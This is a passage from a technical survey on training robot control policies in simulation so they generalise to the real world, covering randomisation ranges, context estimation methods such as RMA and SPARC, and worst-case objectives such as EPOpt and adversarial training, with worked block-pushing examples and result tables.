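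A wide final range is not evidence that the policy works throughout it, because α sets only the average success required across the range. Suppose the robot in the block example earns 1 for stopping the block within 0.25 m of the mark and 0 otherwise, friction never exceeds 1.0, and the training range stays uniform. The best push is then k = 0.75, which succeeds on every floor from 0.6 to 1.0. With α = 0.8, the range can grow to 0.5–1.0, because the push succeeds on 80% of those floors. With α = 0.5, it can grow to 0.2–1.0, even though the robot still fails at a friction of 0.3, where it sends the block 2.5 m. OpenAI's method would stop at about 0.6, because it requires success at each limit separately.

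Tiboni and colleagues tested DORAEMON on a robot arm that pushed a box with an unknown centre of mass, and they randomised 17 settings. They compared it with training on one simulator, training on the full range from the start, OpenAI's method, and LSDR, an earlier method that fits the training distribution to a chosen reference range.

| Method | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
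|---|---|---|
| One simulator | 15% | 13% |
| Full range from the start | 0.02% | 0% |
| OpenAI's method | 30% | 27% |
| LSDR | 38% | 47% |
| DORAEMON | 67% | 60% |

Training on the full range from the start was worse than using no randomisation, and none of the ten policies trained this way learned anything useful. On six simulated tasks, DORAEMON also beat full-range training, even where its distribution eventually grew to cover the full range. A failure with a wide fixed range may therefore mean that the policy was trained on difficult contexts too early, so growing the range is worth trying before concluding that it is too wide.

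The ranking of the automatic methods is less certain. Each real-world result comes from 30 pushes, and DORAEMON's lead over LSDR is 18 successes to 14, which could easily be chance. OpenAI's method had far less computing power here than in the Rubik's Cube project. Tiboni and colleagues attribute its result to the slow growth of its training range, which is plausible because the method has to adjust 34 separate limits.

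DORAEMON can also expand into contexts where no policy could succeed. On two of the six simulated tasks, performance fell late in training, probably for this reason. Tiboni and colleagues therefore kept the policy that had scored best over the full range. They used the same measure to compare methods in simulation, so the simulation scores may be slightly optimistic.

### Settings that make no difference, and effects with no setting

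Randomising more settings does not always help. Jenelten and colleagues varied fewer settings than an earlier project on the same bicycle robot but gave them wider ranges, which made tuning easier. They informally observed no clear benefit from randomising the actuator gains, which determine how strongly each motor corrects an error in position or speed, though this may not apply to other robots. The gains are numbers in the robot's software, so an engineer knows them exactly. Varying them would help mainly by approximating some other motor error.

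Some random variation helps only by making learning faster. The bicycle robot started its episodes at a random forward speed of up to 2 m/s, and Jenelten and colleagues found that this let it discover stable riding almost immediately. A moving bicycle is easier to balance than a stationary one, so this variation would be useful even if the simulator were perfect.

On the hardest simulated trails, a policy trained without any randomisation or sensor noise survived 88% of runs, compared with 78% for a policy trained with both. On the real robot, policies trained without them vibrated strongly and fell immediately. Choosing between the two by their simulated results would therefore have meant picking the one that fails on the robot. The simulated comparison used only one training run for each policy. Because noise and randomisation were removed together, the results do not show which of them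 prevented the falls.

On the last of four days of trail tests, the robot had been trained on slightly wider ranges. The distance it covered before falling did not differ significantly from the distance on two of the three earlier days. Other parts of the system had also changed, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of wider ranges, but any benefit was too small to detect.

After training, Cha and colleagues added springs to TOCABI's simulated joints to test an effect that the training simulator had no setting for. When commanded to walk at 0.8 m/s, policies trained with ordinary randomisation stopped moving forward, and the policies from two training runs collapsed completely.

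Their alternative is to randomise a function instead of a list of numbers. In each perturbed episode, a small neural network with random, untrained weights converts the robot's current state into extra torques of up to 50 newton-metres at the joints. This gives each perturbed robot its own pattern of errors, which can vary with posture and speed in ways that a constant multiplier cannot. Half of the simulated robots run without these disturbances, because the policy otherwise fails to learn a proper gait.

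Policies trained this way still averaged 0.36 m/s with the springs, less than half the commanded speed. When the real robot walked on the laboratory floor, both methods did about equally well. Cha and colleagues then had the robot, with modified feet and extra batteries, walk on a 6 cm thick gym mat. The policies from every training run with ordinary randomisation fell, while those trained with random torques crossed the mat every time. This is good evidence that the form of the variation matters as well as its width, although it comes from one robot and only a few training runs.

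### Estimating nearby contexts from one

Sometimes engineers can train in only a few contexts, for example because each one requires building a new robot. Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, use calculus to estimate what would have happened in similar contexts. Their starting point is the Bellman equation, which defines the value Q of taking action a in state s and context c:

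Q(s, a, c) = E[r + γQ(s′, a′, c)]

The value is the immediate reward r plus the discounted value of the next state and action. Chapman and colleagues replace the reward and next state with straight-line estimates around the training context c₀, and call the result the context-enhanced Bellman equation. If an experience in c₀ ended in state s′, the estimate for a context that differs by Δc is

ŝ′ = s′ + (∂s′/∂c) · Δc

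r̂ = r + (∂r/∂c) · Δc + (∂r/∂s′) · (∂s′/∂c) · Δc

During training, the algorithm takes recorded steps, picks a small random Δc for each, and calculates the new outcome. It then trains on the result as if it had come from context c₀ + Δc. The policy observes the context, so it can learn to act differently in each one.

For a given policy, the error in Q is at most proportional to (c − c₀)², so halving the distance from the training context divides the bound by four. This guarantee requires the rewards and transitions to have derivatives with respect to the context that do not change abruptly. The slipping foot described earlier violates this condition too.

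There is also a limit on the discount factor. In the deterministic case, γ must be less than

1 / [(D + D₂ · |c − c₀|) · (1 + L)]

where D is the greatest sensitivity of the next state to the current state, action and context. D₂ limits how quickly that sensitivity changes, and L limits how sharply the policy reacts to a change in state. With γ = 0.99 and L = 1, D has to be about 0.5 or less, so every step must roughly halve any difference between two states. A robot that is starting to fall does the opposite. The method may still work when the condition fails, but the guarantee no longer applies.

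The block example shows how far the straight-line estimate can extrapolate. Suppose the robot trains on a single floor with friction 0.75 but can measure friction during the test. The table compares a robot that ignores the measurement with two that use straight-line estimates. One uses a straight-line estimate only for the sliding distance and calculates the reward exactly from that distance. The other also uses a straight-line estimate for the reward, as Chapman and colleagues do.

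| Test friction | Ignores friction | Estimates distance | Estimates distance and reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.07 m too far | Less than 0.01 m too far | 0.01 m too far |
| 0.5 | 0.50 m too far | 0.13 m too far | 0.20 m too far |
| 0.3 | 1.50 m too far | 0.56 m too far | 0.82 m too far |
| 1.0 | 0.25 m short | 0.13 m too far | 0.50 m too far |

Both estimates work well close to the training floor. Further away, estimating the reward as well can do more harm than good. At friction 1.0, doing so doubles the error of the robot that ignores friction. Where the reward formula is known, calculating the reward from the estimated next state is safer.

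Chapman and colleagues compared their method with ordinary training in one context and with local domain randomisation, which had the advantage of running real simulations of the nearby contexts. In most tests on simulated pendulums and running robots, their method performed about as well as local randomisation and better than ordinary training. But for a four-legged robot that had to run in a given direction, their method did worse than local randomisation for some directions. For a simulated cheetah with target speeds above 2.6, ordinary training did best.

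These experiments did not include real robots, and the method requires a visible context, deterministic transitions and known derivatives. In a simulator where friction is easy to change, ordinary randomisation is simpler and avoids the approximation error. The estimates are more useful where derivatives are available but new training environments are hard to create.

### A procedure for setting the ranges

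The evidence suggests an order of steps for choosing the training range, but it does not support one standard width. The robot that carries loads over slippery ground can serve as an example.

1. **Measure first.** Weigh the robot, time its delays and centre the ranges on the results. Lee recommends randomising only the uncertainty that remains, especially for tasks that need precision.

2. **Give each setting its own width.** It should cover the measurement error and the changes expected in use. Tayal varies a drone's arm length by only 2%, since anyone can measure it with a ruler, but its air drag by 30%. Tayal also advises always including motor lag and control delay, which are often the largest missing effects on small drones. For the load-carrying robot, the load needs a wide range because it changes with every delivery.

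3. **Set the timing and the links between settings.** The load stays fixed for an episode, while sensor noise changes at every step. The simulator should draw heavy loads and low friction together as often as the shift statement predicts.

4. **Check that the extremes are possible.** Train a separate policy only on the heaviest load and the most slippery ground. If it still fails after plenty of practice, that corner may be impossible for the robot, and including it could disrupt the rest of the training.

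5. **Compare several widths.** Train with the estimated ranges, with ranges half as wide and with ranges one and a half times as wide, using several training runs for each. Compare the policies under normal conditions and on the validation sets, and keep the final test out of the decision. If the widest ranges prevent learning, start narrow and let them grow.

6. **Remove settings one at a time.** If performance on the validation sets stays the same without a setting, leaving it out makes later tuning easier. A setting that matters only on hardware will look useless in this check, so keep any that represent a known difference between the simulator and the robot.

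7. **List the effects that still have no setting.** For the load-carrying robot, these might include a load that shifts inside its box. The engineer can add a model of the moving load or train with random torques.

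## Letting the policy identify its environment while it acts

A policy with memory of the episode so far can identify its environment and adapt to it, instead of using the same compromise behaviour in every environment. The theoretical bounds on the sim-to-real value gap assume a policy with such memory.

Suppose the block-pushing robot gets two pushes per episode and can measure how far the first one moves the block. It begins with a gentle test push of k = 0.1, which moves the block d = 0.1/μ metres. On the training floors, d lies between 0.1 m (μ = 1.0) and 0.2 m (μ = 0.5). Covering the remaining 1 − d metres takes a second push of

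k₂ = μ · (1 − d) = 0.1/d − 0.1

The block then stops at exactly 1 m on every training floor, whereas the best single push had a root-mean-square error of 0.20 m.

The formula is just as exact on a floor with friction 0.3, but a trained network has only learned a curve that fits the training floors, and that curve can differ from the formula on other floors.

| Rule for the second push | Largest miss on training floors | Result at friction 0.3 |
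|---|---|---|
| Exact formula | None | Exact |
| Straight line through the two ends of the training range | 0.13 m | 0.67 m short |
| Exact formula up to d = 0.2 m, then constant | None | 0.67 m too far |

On the slippery floor, the test push moves the block 0.33 m, further than in any training episode. The straight-line rule then gives a negative push, so the robot leaves the block where it is. The rule that levels off treats the slide as 0.2 m, so the robot pushes too hard, although this rule and the exact formula have identical training results. Both imperfect rules still miss by about half as much as the best fixed push, which sent the block 1.31 m too far.

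The size of the test push matters too. If the robot overestimates the first slide by 1 cm on the grippiest floor, the block ends up 9 cm short after a test push of 0.1 but only 2 cm short after a test push of 0.4. But on the floor with friction 0.3, a test push of 0.4 sends the block to 1.33 m, which is already past the mark.

### When a fully observed task is still uncertain

In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the observation leaves out something that affects what happens next, such as the friction of the floor. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, argue that limited training effectively makes a problem partially observable even when the observation leaves nothing out.

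In their example, a robot has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. With practice it reads the maps of the training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it does better by looking through the windows, even though that was the worse choice in every training zoo. A robot that might misread the map is in much the same position as one without a map, even though the map shows where the otters are.

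Ghosh and colleagues call the resulting problem the epistemic POMDP, where "epistemic" means that the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. It works as follows:

1. Start with a prior distribution over possible MDPs and update it on the training data D. The result, P(M | D), gives a probability to each MDP M that the data leave open.
2. Draw one MDP from this distribution at the start of each episode.
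3. Let the policy act in it until the episode ends. The policy sees the state but not which MDP it is in.

If the prior is correct, a policy's expected return in this problem equals its expected return in the test:

expected test return = E[J(π, M)], with M drawn from P(M | D)

The best policy for this problem generally needs memory, because earlier events in the episode are evidence about M. It may also take actions that are not optimal in any of the possible MDPs, such as looking through the windows.

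Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and guesses what it is until it gets the answer right, losing one point for each wrong guess. DQN, a standard algorithm, learned to give one fixed answer per picture. That is optimal on the training pictures, but on a new picture the agent may repeat the same wrong answer until the episode ends. An agent that ruled out its wrong guesses scored just as well in training and better on new pictures.

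Suppose a new picture shows a shirt with probability 0.8 and a coat with probability 0.2. An agent that eliminates wrong answers makes 0.2 wrong guesses on average. One that always answers "shirt" never finishes when the picture shows a coat. The best strategy without memory is to guess at random in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities, which means answering "shirt" two times in three. This strategy averages 0.8 wrong guesses, four times as many as elimination.

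Their algorithm, LEEP (linked ensembles for the epistemic POMDP), approximates the best memoryless policy by combining several:

1. Draw levels from the training set at random, with replacement, to make a separate set for each of four policies. Each set stands for one version of the game that the data leave open.
2. Train each policy on its own set with PPO, and penalise it for disagreeing with the combined policy.
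3. Form the combined policy by giving each action the highest probability that any of the four policies gives it, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

The combined policy acts decisively when the four policies agree and varies its actions when they disagree, so an agent that is stuck will eventually try something else.

Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on four Procgen games using the standard protocol. It scored higher than PPO on Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and about the same on BigFish. With only 50 Maze levels instead of the usual 200, PPO's test return fell during training to below that of the untrained policy. LEEP avoided this decline. An ensemble without the penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP, so LEEP's gain did not come only from having four policies.

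Procgen's standard protocol draws training and test levels from the same distribution, so these results are not evidence of domain generalisation. Resampling the training levels cannot represent a game from a different source. For a real robot, the prior would have to include environments like the real one, which is very similar to the earlier assumption that the real system belongs to the simulator family.

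### Ways to infer the context

The simplest design gives the policy its recent observations and actions, or a recurrent memory that it updates at every step, and trains everything on reward. OpenAI's cube-solving robot hand used a recurrent memory. In *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Röder, Benad and colleagues (2025) point out that a single fixed-size memory has to hold the context, the robot's changing state and sensor noise, so information about the context may arrive late or get lost.

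They add a separate encoder, a network that turns a short window of recent steps into a few numbers describing the context. They prove that a window of order log(1/δ)/λ steps is enough to capture all but a fraction δ of the information about the context, where λ measures how quickly past events stop mattering. The proof assumes that the dynamics vary smoothly with the context and that the robot's actions are varied enough to reveal it.

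Another design estimates the physical parameters explicitly. Yu and co-workers proposed it in 2017, according to Iannotta, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* An estimator reads the recent history and outputs values such as friction and mass, and the policy receives these values with the current observation. Because the simulator knows the true context c, training can minimise the squared error of the estimate ĉ:

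loss = ‖ĉ − c‖²

Different parameters can have the same effect, which makes this target harder than it needs to be. In the earlier example with friction f and gravity g, the block's sliding distance depends only on f·g. If a test push shows that f·g = 0.5, the training contexts that fit are (0.5, 1) and (1, 0.5). An estimator trained on squared error outputs their average, (0.75, 0.75), whose product is 0.56. A robot that used those values would push the block 12.5 cm too far, even though the test push was enough to determine the correct product.

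Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, avoid the problem by estimating only what the policy needs. RMA (rapid motor adaptation) trains a walking policy in two stages with privileged information, here 17 numbers such as friction, payload and motor strength:

1. An encoder compresses the 17 numbers into eight, and the policy receives those eight along with the robot's state and previous action. Reinforcement learning trains both networks together, so the eight numbers retain what is useful for choosing actions.
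2. The policy then stays fixed while another network, the adaptation module, learns to produce the same eight numbers from the last half-second of states and actions. Its loss is ‖ẑ − z‖², where z is the encoder's output and ẑ is the module's estimate.
3. During the second stage, the simulated robot walks using the module's own estimates, which are poor at first. The training data therefore include stumbles, which would be rare if the robot always had the correct numbers.
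4. The real robot doesn't need the encoder. The policy sends commands 100 times a second, and the adaptation module updates its estimate ten times a second.

Researchers often call the fully informed policy the teacher and the policy that can run on the robot the student. In RMA, the student copies only the teacher's description of the environment, while in an earlier method by Lee and co-workers (2020), the student also copied the teacher's actions.

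Kumar and colleagues tested the policy on the A1, a four-legged robot weighing about 12 kg, without training it on the hardware. The robot never failed in their trials on sand, mud, hiking trails and tall grass. It succeeded in 80% of trials on piles of cement and pebbles, and in 70% when walking down steps on a trail. The simulator had contained no soft ground, plants or steps.

These results appear to conflict with Kumar and colleagues' condition that training should cover the situations the robot will meet. A plausible explanation is that soft ground affected the legs much as some simulated mixture of rough terrain, friction and load did. The eight numbers don't have to describe the ground correctly as long as they lead to suitable actions. A policy that took the whole history directly, with no separate module, walked unnaturally and performed poorly in simulation.

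### One training stage instead of two

SPARC ("single-phase adaptation for robust control") is the method behind the racing results described earlier. Grooten and colleagues train the teacher and the student at the same time. The student's target keeps changing as the teacher improves, but nobody has to decide which version of the teacher to freeze. The student also drives during training, so it learns from the consequences of its own errors.

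The table shows the share of held-out, unusual cars that completed a lap, averaged over three training runs.

| Method | Information used in the test | Grand Valley | Nürburgring | Catalunya Rallycross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No context | Current observation | 95.2% | 81.9% | 100% |
| History only | Observation and history | 92.6% | 86.7% | 99.3% |
| RMA | Observation and history | 97.1% | 78.0% | 100% |
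| SPARC | Observation and history | 98.1% | 89.0% | 100% |
| True context | Observation and the car's real features | 90.9% | 89.6% | 85.3% |

SPARC beats RMA by a wide margin on the Nürburgring but by only one percentage point at Grand Valley, a difference that could be due to chance. On the Nürburgring, RMA did worse than a policy given no history, even with the training cars (88% against 96%). Grooten and colleagues suspect that an adaptation module trained against a single frozen teacher fits some cars better than others.

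In a more controlled test, the policies trained on one car with engine power and mass between 75% and 125% of normal, then drove it at up to 50% above and below normal. Outside the training range, SPARC failed to complete one of 960 laps, RMA failed to complete eight, and the policy with no context failed to complete 12, so this test was fairly easy for all the methods. SPARC's advantage was also small on two of three simulated robots in winds up to twice as strong as in training. None of the experiments used a physical robot.

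### Estimated context on a real robot

Iannotta and colleagues tested whether estimating the context helps a real robot arm push a box to within 3 cm of a target. They trained policies in simulation with random masses and friction coefficients, and in a second version they also varied the box's centre of mass. The estimator learned from one of three signals: the true parameters, the error in predicting the next state, or the policy's own training objective. For each version, they tested every policy five times on each of 12 combinations of box and surface.

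| Estimator's training signal | Real success, centre of mass fixed | Real success, centre of mass varied |
|---|---|---|
| No estimator | 69% | 32% |
| True parameters | 71% | 33% |
| Prediction of the next state | 78% | 48% |
| Policy's own objective | 78% | 31% |

Predicting the next state worked best overall. One reason may be that, as with f and g, information about how the box will move is more useful to a policy than the value of each parameter. Estimating the true parameters hardly changed the success rate, and with a varied centre of mass it led to a lower average reward than using no estimator. Training on the policy's objective was unreliable. One of the three runs failed even in simulation, while the best succeeded in 63% of real attempts with a varied centre of mass.

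Iannotta and colleagues report in their abstract that policies with an estimated context did better in all settings. With a varied centre of mass, however, only the ones that predicted the next state had a higher average reward on the real robot. The estimate also did not close the gap between simulation and reality. With a fixed centre of mass, it raised success from 93% to 99% in simulation and from 69% to 78% on the robot, so the drop from simulation to the robot was 21 percentage points with the estimate and 24 without it.

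### When the true context does not help

Within the training range, policies given the true values often do better than policies given estimates, but they can do worse outside it. In Grooten and colleagues' experiments, the policy that received each car's true features was the fastest on all three tracks with training cars. With unusual cars, it completed fewer laps than any other policy at Grand Valley and Catalunya. Its network had never received such values, so its response to them was arbitrary, like the block-pushing curves beyond d = 0.2 m.

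The supplied context can also be incomplete. After an update changed the game's physics, the true-context policy failed to finish with about 10% of the unusual cars, compared with fewer than 5% for SPARC. The car's listed features were still correct but did not include the new physics, whereas SPARC's policy could respond to how the car actually moved.

Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad (2024), in *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, report a case where giving the policy the true context worsened performance even in training. They varied the torso mass of Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. Over all of training, the policy that received the mass accumulated a score of −20,673, compared with 57,552 for a policy without it. The cause may be scale, since masses of 25 to 75 may dominate joint angles of around 1 unless rescaled. *Contextualize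 Me* had also found that direct access to the context does not always help.

On another task, the true context was essential. A car had to build up speed to climb a hill, and in half of the training contexts its engine worked in reverse. The policy given the engine's power scored 1,104,599 over training, compared with 1,722 for the policy without it. A reversed engine requires the opposite command, whereas a change in torso mass may require only a slight change of gait.

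### Reversed and swapped controls

*Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* studies such reversals with its Actuator Inversion Benchmark, which also includes tasks that swap two controls. Domain randomisation without memory works badly here because averaging "full left" and "full right" results in no action. In a task where the agent pushes a mass to a goal, randomised training scored 16 out of 100 on held-out contexts when the controls could be reversed, and 61 when friction varied instead.

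A policy that detects the reversal still has to change its behaviour sharply. Most designs simply add the estimated context to the policy's inputs, and the network has to learn how to turn a change in those inputs into the opposite action. The paper uses a hypernetwork instead, which is a network that outputs weights for another network. Its method has three parts:

1. An encoder turns recent steps into eight numbers that describe the context.
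2. The hypernetwork turns those numbers into the weights of a small module. The weights multiply the signals passing through the module, so changing their sign can reverse an action.
3. The policy, the value function and a model that predicts the next state all use the same module weights. Only prediction errors train the encoder and the hypernetwork.

The table gives average scores, scaled from 0 to 1, on held-out contexts. In the tasks with gradual changes, one policy can do reasonably well in every context. The other tasks require incompatible actions in different contexts, such as opposite or swapped commands.

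| Method | Gradual changes | Incompatible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation, no memory | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Recurrent policy | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| True context added to the inputs | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Shared hypernetwork | 0.59 | 0.73 |

Memory helps little when the changes are gradual but a lot when they require incompatible actions. In that case, the hypernetwork adds a further 0.10 over an ordinary recurrent policy and outperforms a policy that receives the true context.

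In the held-out tests, only the continuous settings went outside their training ranges. In the mass-pushing task, for instance, the training masses were 0.5 to 1.5 and the test masses were 0.1 to 0.5 and 1.5 to 2.0. Normal and reversed controls both occurred in training, so the tests did not measure whether the policies could adapt to a reversal they had never seen. An engineer who suspects that a real robot's motor wires could be swapped should therefore include that fault in the simulator.

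The choice of training signal matters more for reversals. When the paper let the policy's own objective alter the shared hypernetwork, returns fell almost to zero on the tested tasks with incompatible actions. Ndir and colleagues similarly found that training the encoder on the policy's objective worked worse than predicting the next state for the car with the reversible engine, though it worked better in their other three tasks. The car's first movement reveals whether the engine is reversed, while the reward for reaching the hilltop comes much later.

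### When the policy misreads its environment

An encoder is reliable only for histories like those it trained on. Ndir and colleagues trained a controller on pendulums with lengths from 0.07 to 1.58 and tested it on lengths from 0.01 to 10. On their scale, a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained only at the standard length scores 1. Their method scored 1.01 inside the training range and −0.03 outside it, no better than random. An encoder trained to predict the next state scored 0.47 inside the range and −0.48 outside it.

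Performance doesn't always collapse outside the training range. In the same study, the scores for Ant and for a pole balanced on a cart were slightly higher outside the range than inside it. A rough estimate of the context is enough unless the best action depends strongly on it, as it does for the block.

A policy can also misidentify a familiar context early in an episode, before it has enough observations. In a pendulum experiment by Iannotta and colleagues, estimators that used the last 10 steps usually did slightly better than those that used the last 30. They attribute this to the longer window taking more steps to fill, so the policy has to act on an incomplete window for longer.

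The hardest errors to notice come from effects that the simulator lacks, because the history may look normal. On the earlier floor, the friction coefficient is 0.5 plus 0.1 for every metre per second of speed. The test push of 0.1 is slow, so the block slides 0.17 m and the robot infers a friction coefficient of 0.59, well within its training range. The second push is more than twice as fast and meets an average friction of about 0.70, so the block stops 13 cm short of the mark. The robot with the single fixed push would have stopped it 6 cm short. If the adaptive robot has a third push and updates its estimate from the second, it can bring the block to within 3 cm of the mark.

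## Optimising for the average or for the worst environment

A policy with memory can adapt to its environment, but the training objective still determines which environments it learns to handle well. Domain randomisation maximises the average return across simulated environments, so a policy can score well in training while failing badly in a few of them. Other objectives give those failures more weight.

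### Four objectives for the sliding block

G(π, c) is again the expected return of policy π in context c, and G*(c) is the best return any policy could achieve there. C is the set of contexts the engineer wants to cover. In a fraction ε of those contexts, the policy's return is at or below q_ε.

| Objective | Formula |
|---|---|
| Average return | max over π of E[G(π, c)] |
| Worst-case return | max over π of min over c in C of G(π, c) |
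| Average over the worst fraction | max over π of E[G(π, c) ∣ G(π, c) ≤ q_ε] |
| Minimax regret | min over π of max over c in C of [G*(c) − G(π, c)] |

Regret is another name for the shortfall Δ(π, c) in the earlier guarantees.

For the block-pushing robot with one push and hidden friction between 0.5 and 1.0, the worst miss is always at one end of the range. The block goes 2k − 1 metres too far when friction is 0.5 and stops 1 − k metres short when it is 1.0. Raising k makes the first miss larger and the second smaller, so the worst miss is smallest when the two are equal, at k = 2/3.

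| Objective | Best push k | Mean squared error | Largest miss | Miss at friction 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.693 | 0.0391 | 0.39 m | 1.31 m |
| Worst tenth of floors | 0.673 | 0.0399 | 0.35 m | 1.24 m |
| Worst floor, or minimax regret | 0.667 | 0.0405 | 0.33 m | 1.22 m |

In this example, worst-case training reduces the largest miss by 5 cm and raises the mean squared error by only 4%. It helps little on floors outside the chosen set. On a floor with friction 0.3, the block still slides 2.22 m. Minimax regret gives the same push as worst-case return because the best achievable return, G*, is zero on every floor.

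### Robust MDPs

A robust MDP replaces the single transition function with a set of possible ones, the uncertainty set. As *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) defines it, a policy's robust return is its lowest expected return over that set. If the worst transition can be chosen separately for each state and action, the best robust value of a state satisfies a modified Bellman equation:

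V(s) = max over a of min over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ P(s′) · [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

where the sum runs over next states s′ and 𝒫(s, a) contains the possible distributions of the next state. Robust value iteration solves the equation by repetition:

1. Start with any guess for V.
2. For each state and action, find the distribution in 𝒫(s, a) that gives the lowest value.
3. Set V(s) to the highest of these values over all actions.
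4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until V stops changing. Each round shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ.

The condition of separate choices is called rectangularity. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) describes a looser version that requires separate choices only for each state and keeps many of the same advantages. Grand-Clément (2026) explains in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that these conditions make optimal policies efficient to compute. Without them, even finding the worst-case return of a fixed policy can be NP-hard, according to *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025).

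Rectangularity conflicts with the definition of a context, which stays constant during an episode. In a rectangular model, the floor can be slippery for one push and grippy for the next, so the robot learns nothing about the second push from the earlier test push of k = 0.1. It has 0.8 to 0.9 m left to cover, and its best second push can miss by a third of that distance, up to 0.30 m, whereas with constant friction it was exact. A rectangular model can therefore make the policy more cautious than the real problem requires, and it removes much of the benefit of memory.

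### Training on the worst episodes

Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, use the average over the worst fraction, which finance calls the conditional value at risk. Their algorithm changes ordinary randomised training in one step:

1. Draw 240 simulators from the training distribution and run one episode in each.
2. Rank the episodes by return and keep the lowest fraction ε. With ε = 0.1, that leaves 24 episodes.
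3. Update the policy on those episodes only, then repeat.

Because each simulator contributes one episode, the selection can also include an unlucky episode from an easy simulator. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that starting with a small ε made training unstable, because the policy needs good episodes to learn what works. They therefore began with ε = 1, which is ordinary randomised training, and lowered it later.

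They tested policies for a simulated one-legged hopping robot on a grid of masses, frictions and joint properties.

| ε | Average return | 10th percentile of returns | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,224 | 1,354 | 1,198 |
| 0.5 | 3,122 | 1,196 | 984 |
| 0.2 | 3,097 | 1,833 | 1,527 |
| 0.1 | 3,063 | 2,848 | 1,618 |
| 0.05 | 2,889 | 2,633 | 1,662 |

Lowering ε from 1 to 0.1 reduced the average return by 5% and more than doubled the 10th percentile. Lowering it further to 0.05 reduced the average again and barely raised the 5th percentile, perhaps because each update then used only 12 episodes. The results at ε = 0.5 are worse than those from ordinary training in all three columns, so some of the smaller differences are probably noise.

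In another experiment, every training simulator had the same torso mass, and the policy still worked over a broad range of masses. This is better evidence of domain generalisation than the results in the table, because the mass did not vary in training. As expected, the range was narrower than when training also varied the mass.

### An adversary that pushes the robot

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, approximate worst-case training without listing uncertain settings. Their method, RARL, treats errors in the simulator as extra forces. A second policy, the adversary, learns to apply forces that lower the robot's return:

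max over π of min over ν of E[Σ γᵗ · r(s_t, a_t, f_t)]

where π chooses the robot's actions a_t and ν chooses the forces f_t. Training alternates between improving the robot's policy against a fixed adversary and improving the adversary against a fixed robot policy. For the hopping robot, the adversary pushes on the foot. The engineer sets the maximum force, which plays a similar role to ε: a stronger adversary makes training focus on worse outcomes, and one that is too strong makes the task impossible.

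A force can have exactly the same effect as some changes in friction. Suppose training uses a floor with μ = 0.75, and the adversary can apply a forward or backward force of up to a quarter of the block's weight while it slides. The block then behaves as if the friction were anywhere between 0.5 and 1.0, so the best worst-case push is again 0.667.

Alternating training may never find that push. If the adversary pushes forwards, the robot's best response is k = 0.5. Pushing backwards then does more damage, so the adversary switches, and the robot's best response becomes k = 1.0. The adversary then switches back to pushing forwards. The cycle stops if the adversary chooses at random, pushing forwards a third of the time and backwards otherwise, because the robot's best response is then k = 0.667. Practical algorithms make smaller updates, but *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with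 Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) cites work showing that RARL can be unstable even for simple linear systems.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with an adversary (RARL) and 50 without. The best RARL policy scored higher than the best policy trained without an adversary on the running cheetah (5,444 against 5,093) and the two-legged walker (5,854 against 5,418), even with no disturbance in the test. On the hopper and a swimming robot, the scores were about equal. RARL policies also did better when the test changed the robot's mass or the friction, although they had trained with only one value of each.

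### What worst-case training costs

*RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) compared the objectives on five simulated robots, varying three physical settings for each. All the methods built on TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions. One of them, M2TD3, comes from *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (2022). It gives the simulator's settings to the network that predicts returns, then searches for the settings with the lowest predicted return and trains the policy to do better under them.

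The table gives averages over the five robots. In each column, ordinary TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1.

| Method | Worst-case score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 in one simulator | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

M2TD3 achieves about 60% of domain randomisation's improvement in average score, while domain randomisation achieves about half of M2TD3's improvement in worst-case score. RARL does worse than domain randomisation on both measures, and its average score is below that of a policy trained in a single simulator. Training for the worst case can therefore produce a lower worst-case score than training for the average, because the worst-case problem is harder to optimise.

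These results vary a lot between training runs, especially on the task where a humanoid has to stand up. The test grid also covered the same ranges that defined the uncertainty sets, so the scores measure robustness inside those sets.

*Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) reports similar rankings. Domain randomisation had a better worst-case score than RARL in all five tests on simulated robots, though RARL used an older base algorithm. M2TD3 beat domain randomisation in four of the five. No worst-case algorithm was reliably the best. The paper's own method, which replaces the two-player game with a series of ordinary training problems, scored 32.7 on a hopper, where M2TD3 scored 5.3, but 0.9 on a four-legged robot, where M2TD3 scored 4.1.

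*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a larger benchmark, with more than 60 tasks. It can disturb the observations, rewards, actions or the environment itself. The disturbance can be random noise, an adversary's choice or a lasting change such as a longer robot torso, and it can occur at every step or only occasionally.

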